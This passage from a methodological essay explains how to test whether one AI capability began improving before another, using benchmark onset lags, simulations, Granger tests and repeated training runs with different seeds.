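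Noise also moves points off the line. On tests of 100 questions, the rise of 1.2 has a standard error of about 0.4, so three or four models can show a large effect but not a subtle one. The analyst should correct for guessing, then repeat the plot using models from only one company, in case the rise appears only because the third and fourth models came from a company that specialises in mathematics.

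### A test against simultaneous onsets

If the plot suggests a real order, the analyst can test the lag by asking how large it would probably be if both rises had started together:

1. Use the same models for both series, with the same inference budgets, and date both onsets with the same method.
2. Estimate the random error of the lag by resampling whole models, keeping each model's two scores together.
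3. Simulate many histories in which both onsets fall on the same date. Give each series its own noise, slopes, height and length of rise, and date it as if it were real.
4. Compare the observed lag with the lags from these simulated histories.
5. Adjust the result for the number of pairs examined.

Resampling models jointly matters because the errors in the two dates may be correlated. If each onset has a random error of 4 months and the errors are independent, the lag has an error of 5.7 months. A correlation of 0.6, which could arise if both dates depend on the same gaps between releases, for instance, reduces the lag's error to 3.6 months. The correlation may be negative if models specialise, so that a high score in one skill goes with a low score in the other. A correlation of −0.3 would raise the error to 6.4 months. Variants of one model should stay together in the resampling.

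Resampled lags cluster around the observed lag, including any bias it has, so resampling doesn't reveal that bias. Simulating simultaneous onsets is still necessary.

If errors in the real models' mathematics and coding scores tend to be correlated, the simulation must also reproduce that correlation. For two benchmarks that may measure the same ability, the analyst should also simulate a single capability and calculate both scores from it, using each benchmark's difficulty and steepness. This shows how much of the apparent order comes from differences between the tests.

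Suppose the fitted onset is month 8 in mathematics and month 17 in coding, so mathematics leads by 9 months. In histories simulated with simultaneous onsets, the fitted lead for mathematics averages 3 months, with a standard deviation of 4 months. Comparing the 9-month lead with 0 ignores this bias and gives a p-value of 0.02. Correcting for the bias by comparing it with 3 months raises the p-value to 0.13, so the result is compatible with simultaneous onsets.

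The bias depends on the lengths of the two rises, which are uncertain, so the analyst should repeat the simulation with several plausible lengths. If the average simulated lag varies from −1 to −6 months, the p-value varies from 0.05 to 0.45. Publishing only one of these p-values would be misleading.

Two capabilities may have risen at different times even if the test result isn't significant. With the original bias of −3 months, the 95% interval for the true lag runs from −14 to +2 months. A test with a random error of 4 months has at least an 80% chance of detecting a lag only if the lag is about 11 months or longer. The interval is therefore more useful to a forecaster than a statement that the test found no order.

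Comparing more capabilities raises the chance of finding a false order. Five capabilities form ten pairs, and if the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one false result at the 5% level would be 40%. They aren't independent, because each capability appears in four pairs. The simulation can account for this by dating all five series in each simulated history, subtracting each lag's bias, dividing the result by the lag's standard deviation, and recording the largest value. A lag in the real data, scaled the same way, is convincing if it exceeds the largest value in at least 95% of the histories. Slattery and colleagues compared four variables with temperature but made no such adjustment, because even the unadjusted result was not significant.

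AI researchers usually have only one jump to study, while the ice-core researchers had at least 16 warmings. Lags from several AI companies can be averaged, but they are not independent, because the companies copy one another's methods and test their models on the same benchmarks. Slattery and colleagues also warn that averaging makes sense only if the same mechanism caused all the events. If one company's scores jumped because of a new training method and another's because it allowed more computation, their average lag may describe neither company.

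### Lagged correlation and Granger tests

Some methods test for a lag without estimating any onset. Lagged correlation shifts one series in time to find the shift at which the two series match best. Two series that both rise over the years correlate highly at almost any shift, so the analyst has to remove the trends first.

Even then, the best-fitting shift doesn't measure the lag between onsets. Suppose two scores start to rise on the same day, one for 6 months and the other for 18. Their midpoints are 6 months apart, so the curves match best when the shorter rise is delayed by about 6 months, although the onset lag is zero. Comparing monthly changes doesn't help, because the shorter rise falls entirely within the longer one at any delay from 0 to 12 months, and all those delays fit equally well.

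A Granger test checks whether past values of A improve a forecast of B that already uses past values of B. The analyst fits one regression with only B's past and another that adds A's past, then compares their errors. The usual version needs evenly spaced values, and benchmark series rarely have enough of them. If each series has ten scores and the regression uses two past values of each, the analyst has only eight observations to estimate five coefficients.

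The result can also be positive when there is no real order. In the example with different steepness, one capability determines both benchmarks, but the flatter one starts to climb while the steeper one is still near zero. The flatter benchmark's early scores therefore help forecast the steeper one. That may be enough for a forecaster who only wants a warning, but it isn't evidence that one skill must develop before another, because it results from the benchmarks' different curves.

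### Two apparent orders in AI data

Epoch AI's fits put the 2024 bend in time horizons six months after the bend in the capabilities index. A reader could easily infer from these dates that general benchmark performance accelerated before the ability to do long tasks, though Epoch AI did not claim this.

The estimates don't establish which capability accelerated first. The two series don't contain the same models, and their fits have different biases. Because only the index shows a clear jump, the joined fits would date the two accelerations about four months apart even if they were simultaneous. The remaining two months of the estimated gap are small compared with the 90% interval for the date of the bend in the index, which is 17 months wide.

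The two measures may not represent separate capabilities. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with known time horizons to fit a line that predicts the logarithm of the horizon from latent capability. On the other 40%, the line's predictions explained 85% of the variation. Because the relationship is so close, it is reasonable to assume at first that both measures reflect the same progress, and to require strong evidence before concluding that one changed first.

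Epoch AI found that a combined mathematics score accelerated, but detected no acceleration on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. This could be another case of one capability rising first, with coding yet to follow mathematics. But the missing detection doesn't show that coding accelerated later, and the WeirdML series may be too short to show the earlier trend.

To check this, an analyst could simulate WeirdML scores that accelerate on the same date and by the same factor as mathematics. If a straight line still fits many of the simulated series best, the real scores don't show that coding accelerated later. If a straight line is almost never the best fit, the real scores are good evidence that this kind of coding accelerated later, less strongly or not at all. Time horizons are measured on tasks that include a lot of programming, and they did accelerate, so a general delay in coding is less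 likely.

### Which orders survive

We can be most confident about the order when one rise finished before the other began. Suppose early models score 10% in both mathematics and coding, the next several score 30% in mathematics but still 10% in coding, and later models reach 30% in coding too. No reasonable choice of ramp would reverse that order, and a plot of one score against the other would show two separate movements. The ice-core lags don't meet this standard, because Erhardt and colleagues found that every lag relative to sodium was shorter than the transitions themselves.

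When the rises overlap, the lag must be large compared with the combined errors. Suppose a simulation gives a bias between −6 and −1 months and a random error of 4 months, and the remaining effect of difficulty and steepness could be up to 5 months in either direction. In the worst case, the bias and this effect together create a false lead of 11 months, and random error could add 8 more. A lead of 9 months would be weak evidence, while a lead of two years would be hard to explain by these errors. The lag should also have the same sign on raw scores and log-odds, for ramps with and without slopes, and on more than one benchmark for each capability.

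The order in which models reach 50% on two benchmarks can be reliable but reflect the difficulty of the tests more than the order in which the capabilities rose. The commonsense test WinoGrande has a difficulty of 0, and GPT-5 has a latent capability of 2.65. At 0.55 units a year, frontier models would reach 50% on WinoGrande almost five years before they reached 50% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65. Noise of a few months can't reverse that order. But the order would be the same if every skill had improved at the same steady rate, so it doesn't show that common sense started to improve first.

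Claims about when each capability began to improve, or to improve faster, don't depend on difficulty in this way, as long as both tests were sensitive enough to detect the earlier progress. But forecasters have the least data for these claims. If both capabilities began to improve between the same two releases, forecasters can't tell from the scores which came first, however many questions the tests contain. They would need to test models saved between those releases.

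## Orderings within repeated training runs

Developers who save checkpoints can test a model many times between releases. They can also train it again from a new seed, the number that sets the random starting weights and the order of the training text. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 such repeat runs in *PolyPythias*. Baherwani and colleagues studied these and five older runs, ten at each of five model sizes. Runs of the same size share their code, settings and source text, and researchers can run the same test on every checkpoint under the same conditions.

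Average accuracy varied little between seeds. The only two outliers were runs at the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in training loss. But the runs often differed on individual questions. Their agreement settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The onset in an average score may therefore be similar across seeds even if the onsets for single questions differ.

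Public checkpoints are often too far apart to show differences between seeds. The Pythia runs have checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000 but none in between, and all five Pythia models Howe tested learned to copy repeated sequences between those two steps. In Howe's own small models, the slowest seed took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest. A gap that nearly doubles the step count could easily hide a spread of that size.

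### An early signal of copying

Howe's models had two layers and learned an artificial language in which stretches of text repeat. The capability was copying, which means predicting how a sequence continues when it starts again. The early signal was a first-layer attention head that attends to the previous token, a known component of the copying mechanism.

Howe dated the signal to when the head's score reached 0.10. The capability counted as present when the model's advantage in predicting repeated text reached 2 nats on two tests in a row. An advantage of 2 nats means the model assigns about 7.4 times as much probability to the correct token.

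In 30 runs with identical settings, the capability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the signal came 825 to 1,125 steps earlier. The runs reached the signal in almost the same order as they reached the capability, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A training loss threshold chosen with hindsight gave the same correlation, but runs crossed it a median of only 50 steps before the capability appeared.

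Howe then fixed a rule in advance, predicting that the capability would arrive 825 to 1,125 steps after the signal. The prediction was correct for 19 of 20 runs in two new settings. But halving the learning rate made the gap between signal and capability 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. A gap of 975 steps would become about 2,200, so the rule's prediction would be more than 1,000 steps too early.

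The ratio of the two dates was steadier. Over 80 runs, the signal appeared at a median of 0.843 of the time the capability took to appear, with a range from 0.739 to 0.898. Howe fixed a second rule, that the capability arrives at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the signal, before testing it on five runs with a new learning rate. The capability arrived within that range in all five.

### What the ratio depends on

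Both thresholds affect the ratio. Suppose the signal crosses its threshold at step 5,235 and the capability crosses its own at step 6,210, which gives a ratio of 0.843. If a stricter threshold moved the signal's crossing 200 steps later and a looser one moved the capability's 200 steps earlier, the ratio would be 0.904, higher than in any of the 80 runs. The 2-nat threshold also falls after the rise has begun. In the Pythia models, the advantage jumped to 9.7 nats, so 2 nats is about a fifth of the way up.

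The 80 runs also mix two definitions of the signal. In a second artificial language, knowing the previous token is useful in itself, and the head formed in all ten runs where Howe made copying impossible. So for this language, Howe counted the signal only when the head and a slight gain in copying appeared at the same test. This combination gave no false alarms in those ten runs, but it includes an early measurement of the capability it is meant to predict. Another 50 of the 80 runs come from the first experiment and the two settings where the gap stayed near 1,000 steps, so the median mostly describes runs with similar timing.

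A constant ratio doesn't show that the head causes copying. If a lower learning rate makes every stage of training take twice as long, two unrelated milestones at steps 5,000 and 6,000 move to 10,000 and 12,000, and their ratio is unchanged. The high correlation doesn't show causation either, because a slow run may reach all its milestones late.

Five successes in five tests are also weak evidence about how often the rule works. A rule that is right 80% of the time would pass all five tests about a third of the time, and one that is right 70% of the time would pass them all about one time in six. The interval was also easy to hit because it covers nearly the whole range of the 80 earlier runs. For a signal at step 5,000, it is 1,250 steps wide, compared with 300 for the first rule. The actual multiples are stronger evidence than the five passes, since they all lay between 1.16 and 1.23, close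 to the 1.19 that the ratio implies. This supports the ratio for one capability in very small models, and Howe does not claim that it holds for frontier models.

### Orders that vary and orders that repeat

The random seed can change the order in which a model gains abilities, as well as when it gains each one. Baherwani and colleagues trained small models on an artificial task with 16 separate rules, each depending on three of the 16 input bits. The models learned the rules one at a time, in a different order for each seed. The rules were about equally hard and none built on another, so there was no reason to expect a fixed order. An order that repeats across seeds needs an explanation, such as a dependency between abilities, a difference in difficulty, or the way the analyst dates the changes.

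Language models of different families do seem to acquire simple skills in a similar order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested checkpoints from four families on 91 small tasks, such as making a word plural, translating it or reversing its letters. How similar the orders looked depended on the dating rule:

| Date of a skill | Average rank correlation between two models |
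|---|---|
| First checkpoint above 50% accuracy | 0.86 |
| Above 80% for three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 |
| First checkpoint at half of the model's own best score | 0.53 |
| First checkpoint at 80% of its own best score | 0.50 |

Liu and colleagues prefer the fixed thresholds because a weak model can reach half of its own best score while barely able to do the task. Howe also gave up such relative rules after outliers spoiled them twice. But easy tasks reach a fixed threshold sooner, as they do with released models, so a high correlation doesn't show that one skill depends on another.

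Liu and colleagues tested dependency more directly with tasks that combine two simpler ones, such as translating a word and then putting it in capitals. Of 76 combinations, 54 appeared no earlier than either of their parts. That count includes ties, which are likely with about 20 checkpoints per model. In three cases the combination came before both parts, which shouldn't happen if the model needs the parts first.

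Some runs never acquire the capability. Zhao and colleagues randomised the last layers of a 500-million-parameter Qwen model in 80 different ways and trained each version on a mix of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, one group of runs ended near 0% accuracy, and the other reached at least 25%, the level of guessing. Runs in the first group have no onset date, but leaving them out makes the average onset too early, because only runs that succeeded before training ended would count. The analyst should instead record their onset as later than the last checkpoint, as Liu and colleagues did.

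### When A comes first in 20 runs out of 20

If A and B were equally likely to come first, A would lead in all of 20 runs about once in a million experiments. So 20 out of 20 rules out chance, but it doesn't rule out unequal onset biases. Suppose the two always start together, but the dating method puts A too early relative to B:

| Bias of the lag, divided by its random error | A first in one run | A first in all 20 |
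|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | about one in a million |
| 1 | 84% | 3% |
| 2 | 98% | 63% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 97% |

Large tests and frequent checkpoints can make a bias in the estimated lags more misleading by reducing their scatter. A bias of 300 steps is hard to notice when lags scatter by 1,000 steps, but it produces the same order in nearly every run when they scatter by 100.

An influential early study shows how a dating rule can create such a bias. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, from three seeds. In each run, some attention heads first began to link grammatically related words, such as an adjective and its noun. The model then became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Chen and colleagues dated each change to the time $t$ with the largest value of

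$$[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]$$

where $f$ is the score and $\Delta$ is a fixed number of steps. For a ramp with flat sides that lasts at least $\Delta$ steps, this gives the exact onset. For a shorter ramp of $D$ steps, every date from $\Delta-D$ steps before the onset up to the onset gives the same maximum, and a little noise decides between them. With a $\Delta$ of 5,000, the value Chen and colleagues use as an example, a rise that takes 2,000 steps could get a date up to 3,000 steps too early. A slower rise that started at the same moment would seem to come second.

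The curves are better evidence in this case. The attention pattern had already levelled off when grammatical ability jumped, so the order doesn't depend on a small difference between two fitted onsets.

The analyst can expose such errors by varying $\Delta$ and trying other dating rules, but an order that stays the same throughout may still reflect a bias that all the rules share. Simulating simultaneous onsets, as with released models, shows how large that bias could be. Repeated runs make the simulation more realistic because the analyst can measure how noise differs between seeds instead of assuming it.

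More frequent checkpoints can separate changes that would otherwise appear tied. If A really leads by 300 steps and checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, both changes fall between the same two checkpoints in about 70% of runs, so those runs show a tie. With checkpoints every 100 steps, the changes would fall into different gaps in every run. A developer who kept the full training state can resume from the last checkpoint before the change and save more often, instead of repeating the whole run. But, as with finer ice-core data, more checkpoints don't necessarily remove a bias.

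### Changing A to see what happens to B

Chen and colleagues also trained a model with a penalty for attention between grammatically related words, and neither the attention pattern nor the jump in grammatical ability clearly appeared. Dating errors cannot explain that result. But the penalty also made the model worse at filling in missing words, so some of the lost grammatical ability may be due to general damage.

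A similar experiment on copying had the opposite result. In ordinary training, models suddenly learn to copy at about the time they get better at learning a task from examples in the prompt, and many researchers suspected that learning from examples grew out of copying. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, 2025) trained a billion-parameter model but ignored its errors on any token it could have predicted by copying, about 32% of the total. At step 5,000, it continued 13% of repeated random sequences correctly, compared with 94% for an ordinary model. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens left the figure at 94%, so losing training signal in general did not cause the drop.

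The model still learned tasks such as naming a country's capital from a few examples, and at about the same time as the ordinary model. When the examples didn't contain the answer, it finished with an average of 22% over 34 tasks, compared with 15% for the ordinary model. So copying doesn't have to arrive suddenly for a model to learn this ability. But Şahin and colleagues only weakened copying, and their main comparison uses one seed for each kind of training, although two more seeds showed similar trends.

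Removing a component only after training can be misleading because other components may take over its role. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied a two-layer model with eight copying heads in its second layer. Removing the strongest one from the finished model cut accuracy by about one percentage point, although that head could do most of the task alone. They also trained the model with only one of these heads active at a time. Every head learned the task, but the order from fastest to slowest differed from the order in which the heads emerged in the full model. The second head to emerge in the full model was the third slowest on its own. An order seen in normal training may therefore depend on which other components develop at the same time.

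Changing when A appears is often more informative than removing it. If A comes 500, 1,000 or 2,000 steps later in different groups of runs and B is delayed by similar amounts, a constant dating bias can't explain the matching delays. A third, unrelated ability should still appear at its usual step, since otherwise the intervention may have slowed all learning. Şahin and colleagues report that Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, made the copying mechanism in a model with 3 million parameters form earlier, later or not at all by changing the weight of selected training tokens.

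### From training runs to released models

Training runs that differ only in their random seed vary only by chance, whereas released models also differ in data, size and training method. The number of steps before the same ability appears also depends on the company's settings. Aoyama and colleagues found that the batch size and the length of text a model reads at once predict when copying heads form, regardless of the model's size. A lag of 1,000 steps in one company's run is therefore weak evidence about the lag in another's, and weaker evidence about the months between releases. If a capability appears 50 days into a run and its signal comes at 0.843 of that time, the signal is about eight days earlier, and outsiders would first see both in the same release.

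A dependency established by intervention is more likely than a lag to hold in other models. If B can't develop without A, no model trained in a similar way should have B without A, and researchers can check this on any model whose weights are public. Howe found the previous-token head before copying in all seven series of public checkpoints tested, from three model families. In OLMo-2, the head was present after 1 billion training tokens and copying was not. Copying was first detected at 21 billion tokens, so the order is clear under Howe's thresholds but the lag is not. However, the experiment by Şahin and colleagues shows that a different training objective can break an apparent dependency, and companies often change their methods between releases.

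Repeated runs can also improve estimates for released models by showing how much scores vary by luck. If the final scores of ten seeds of one model vary by 2 points, a simulation of release data should include at least that much variation between models, in addition to the error from the choice of questions. Seeds of a small model may vary more than those of a large one, so the figure should come from the largest model the analyst can train several times.
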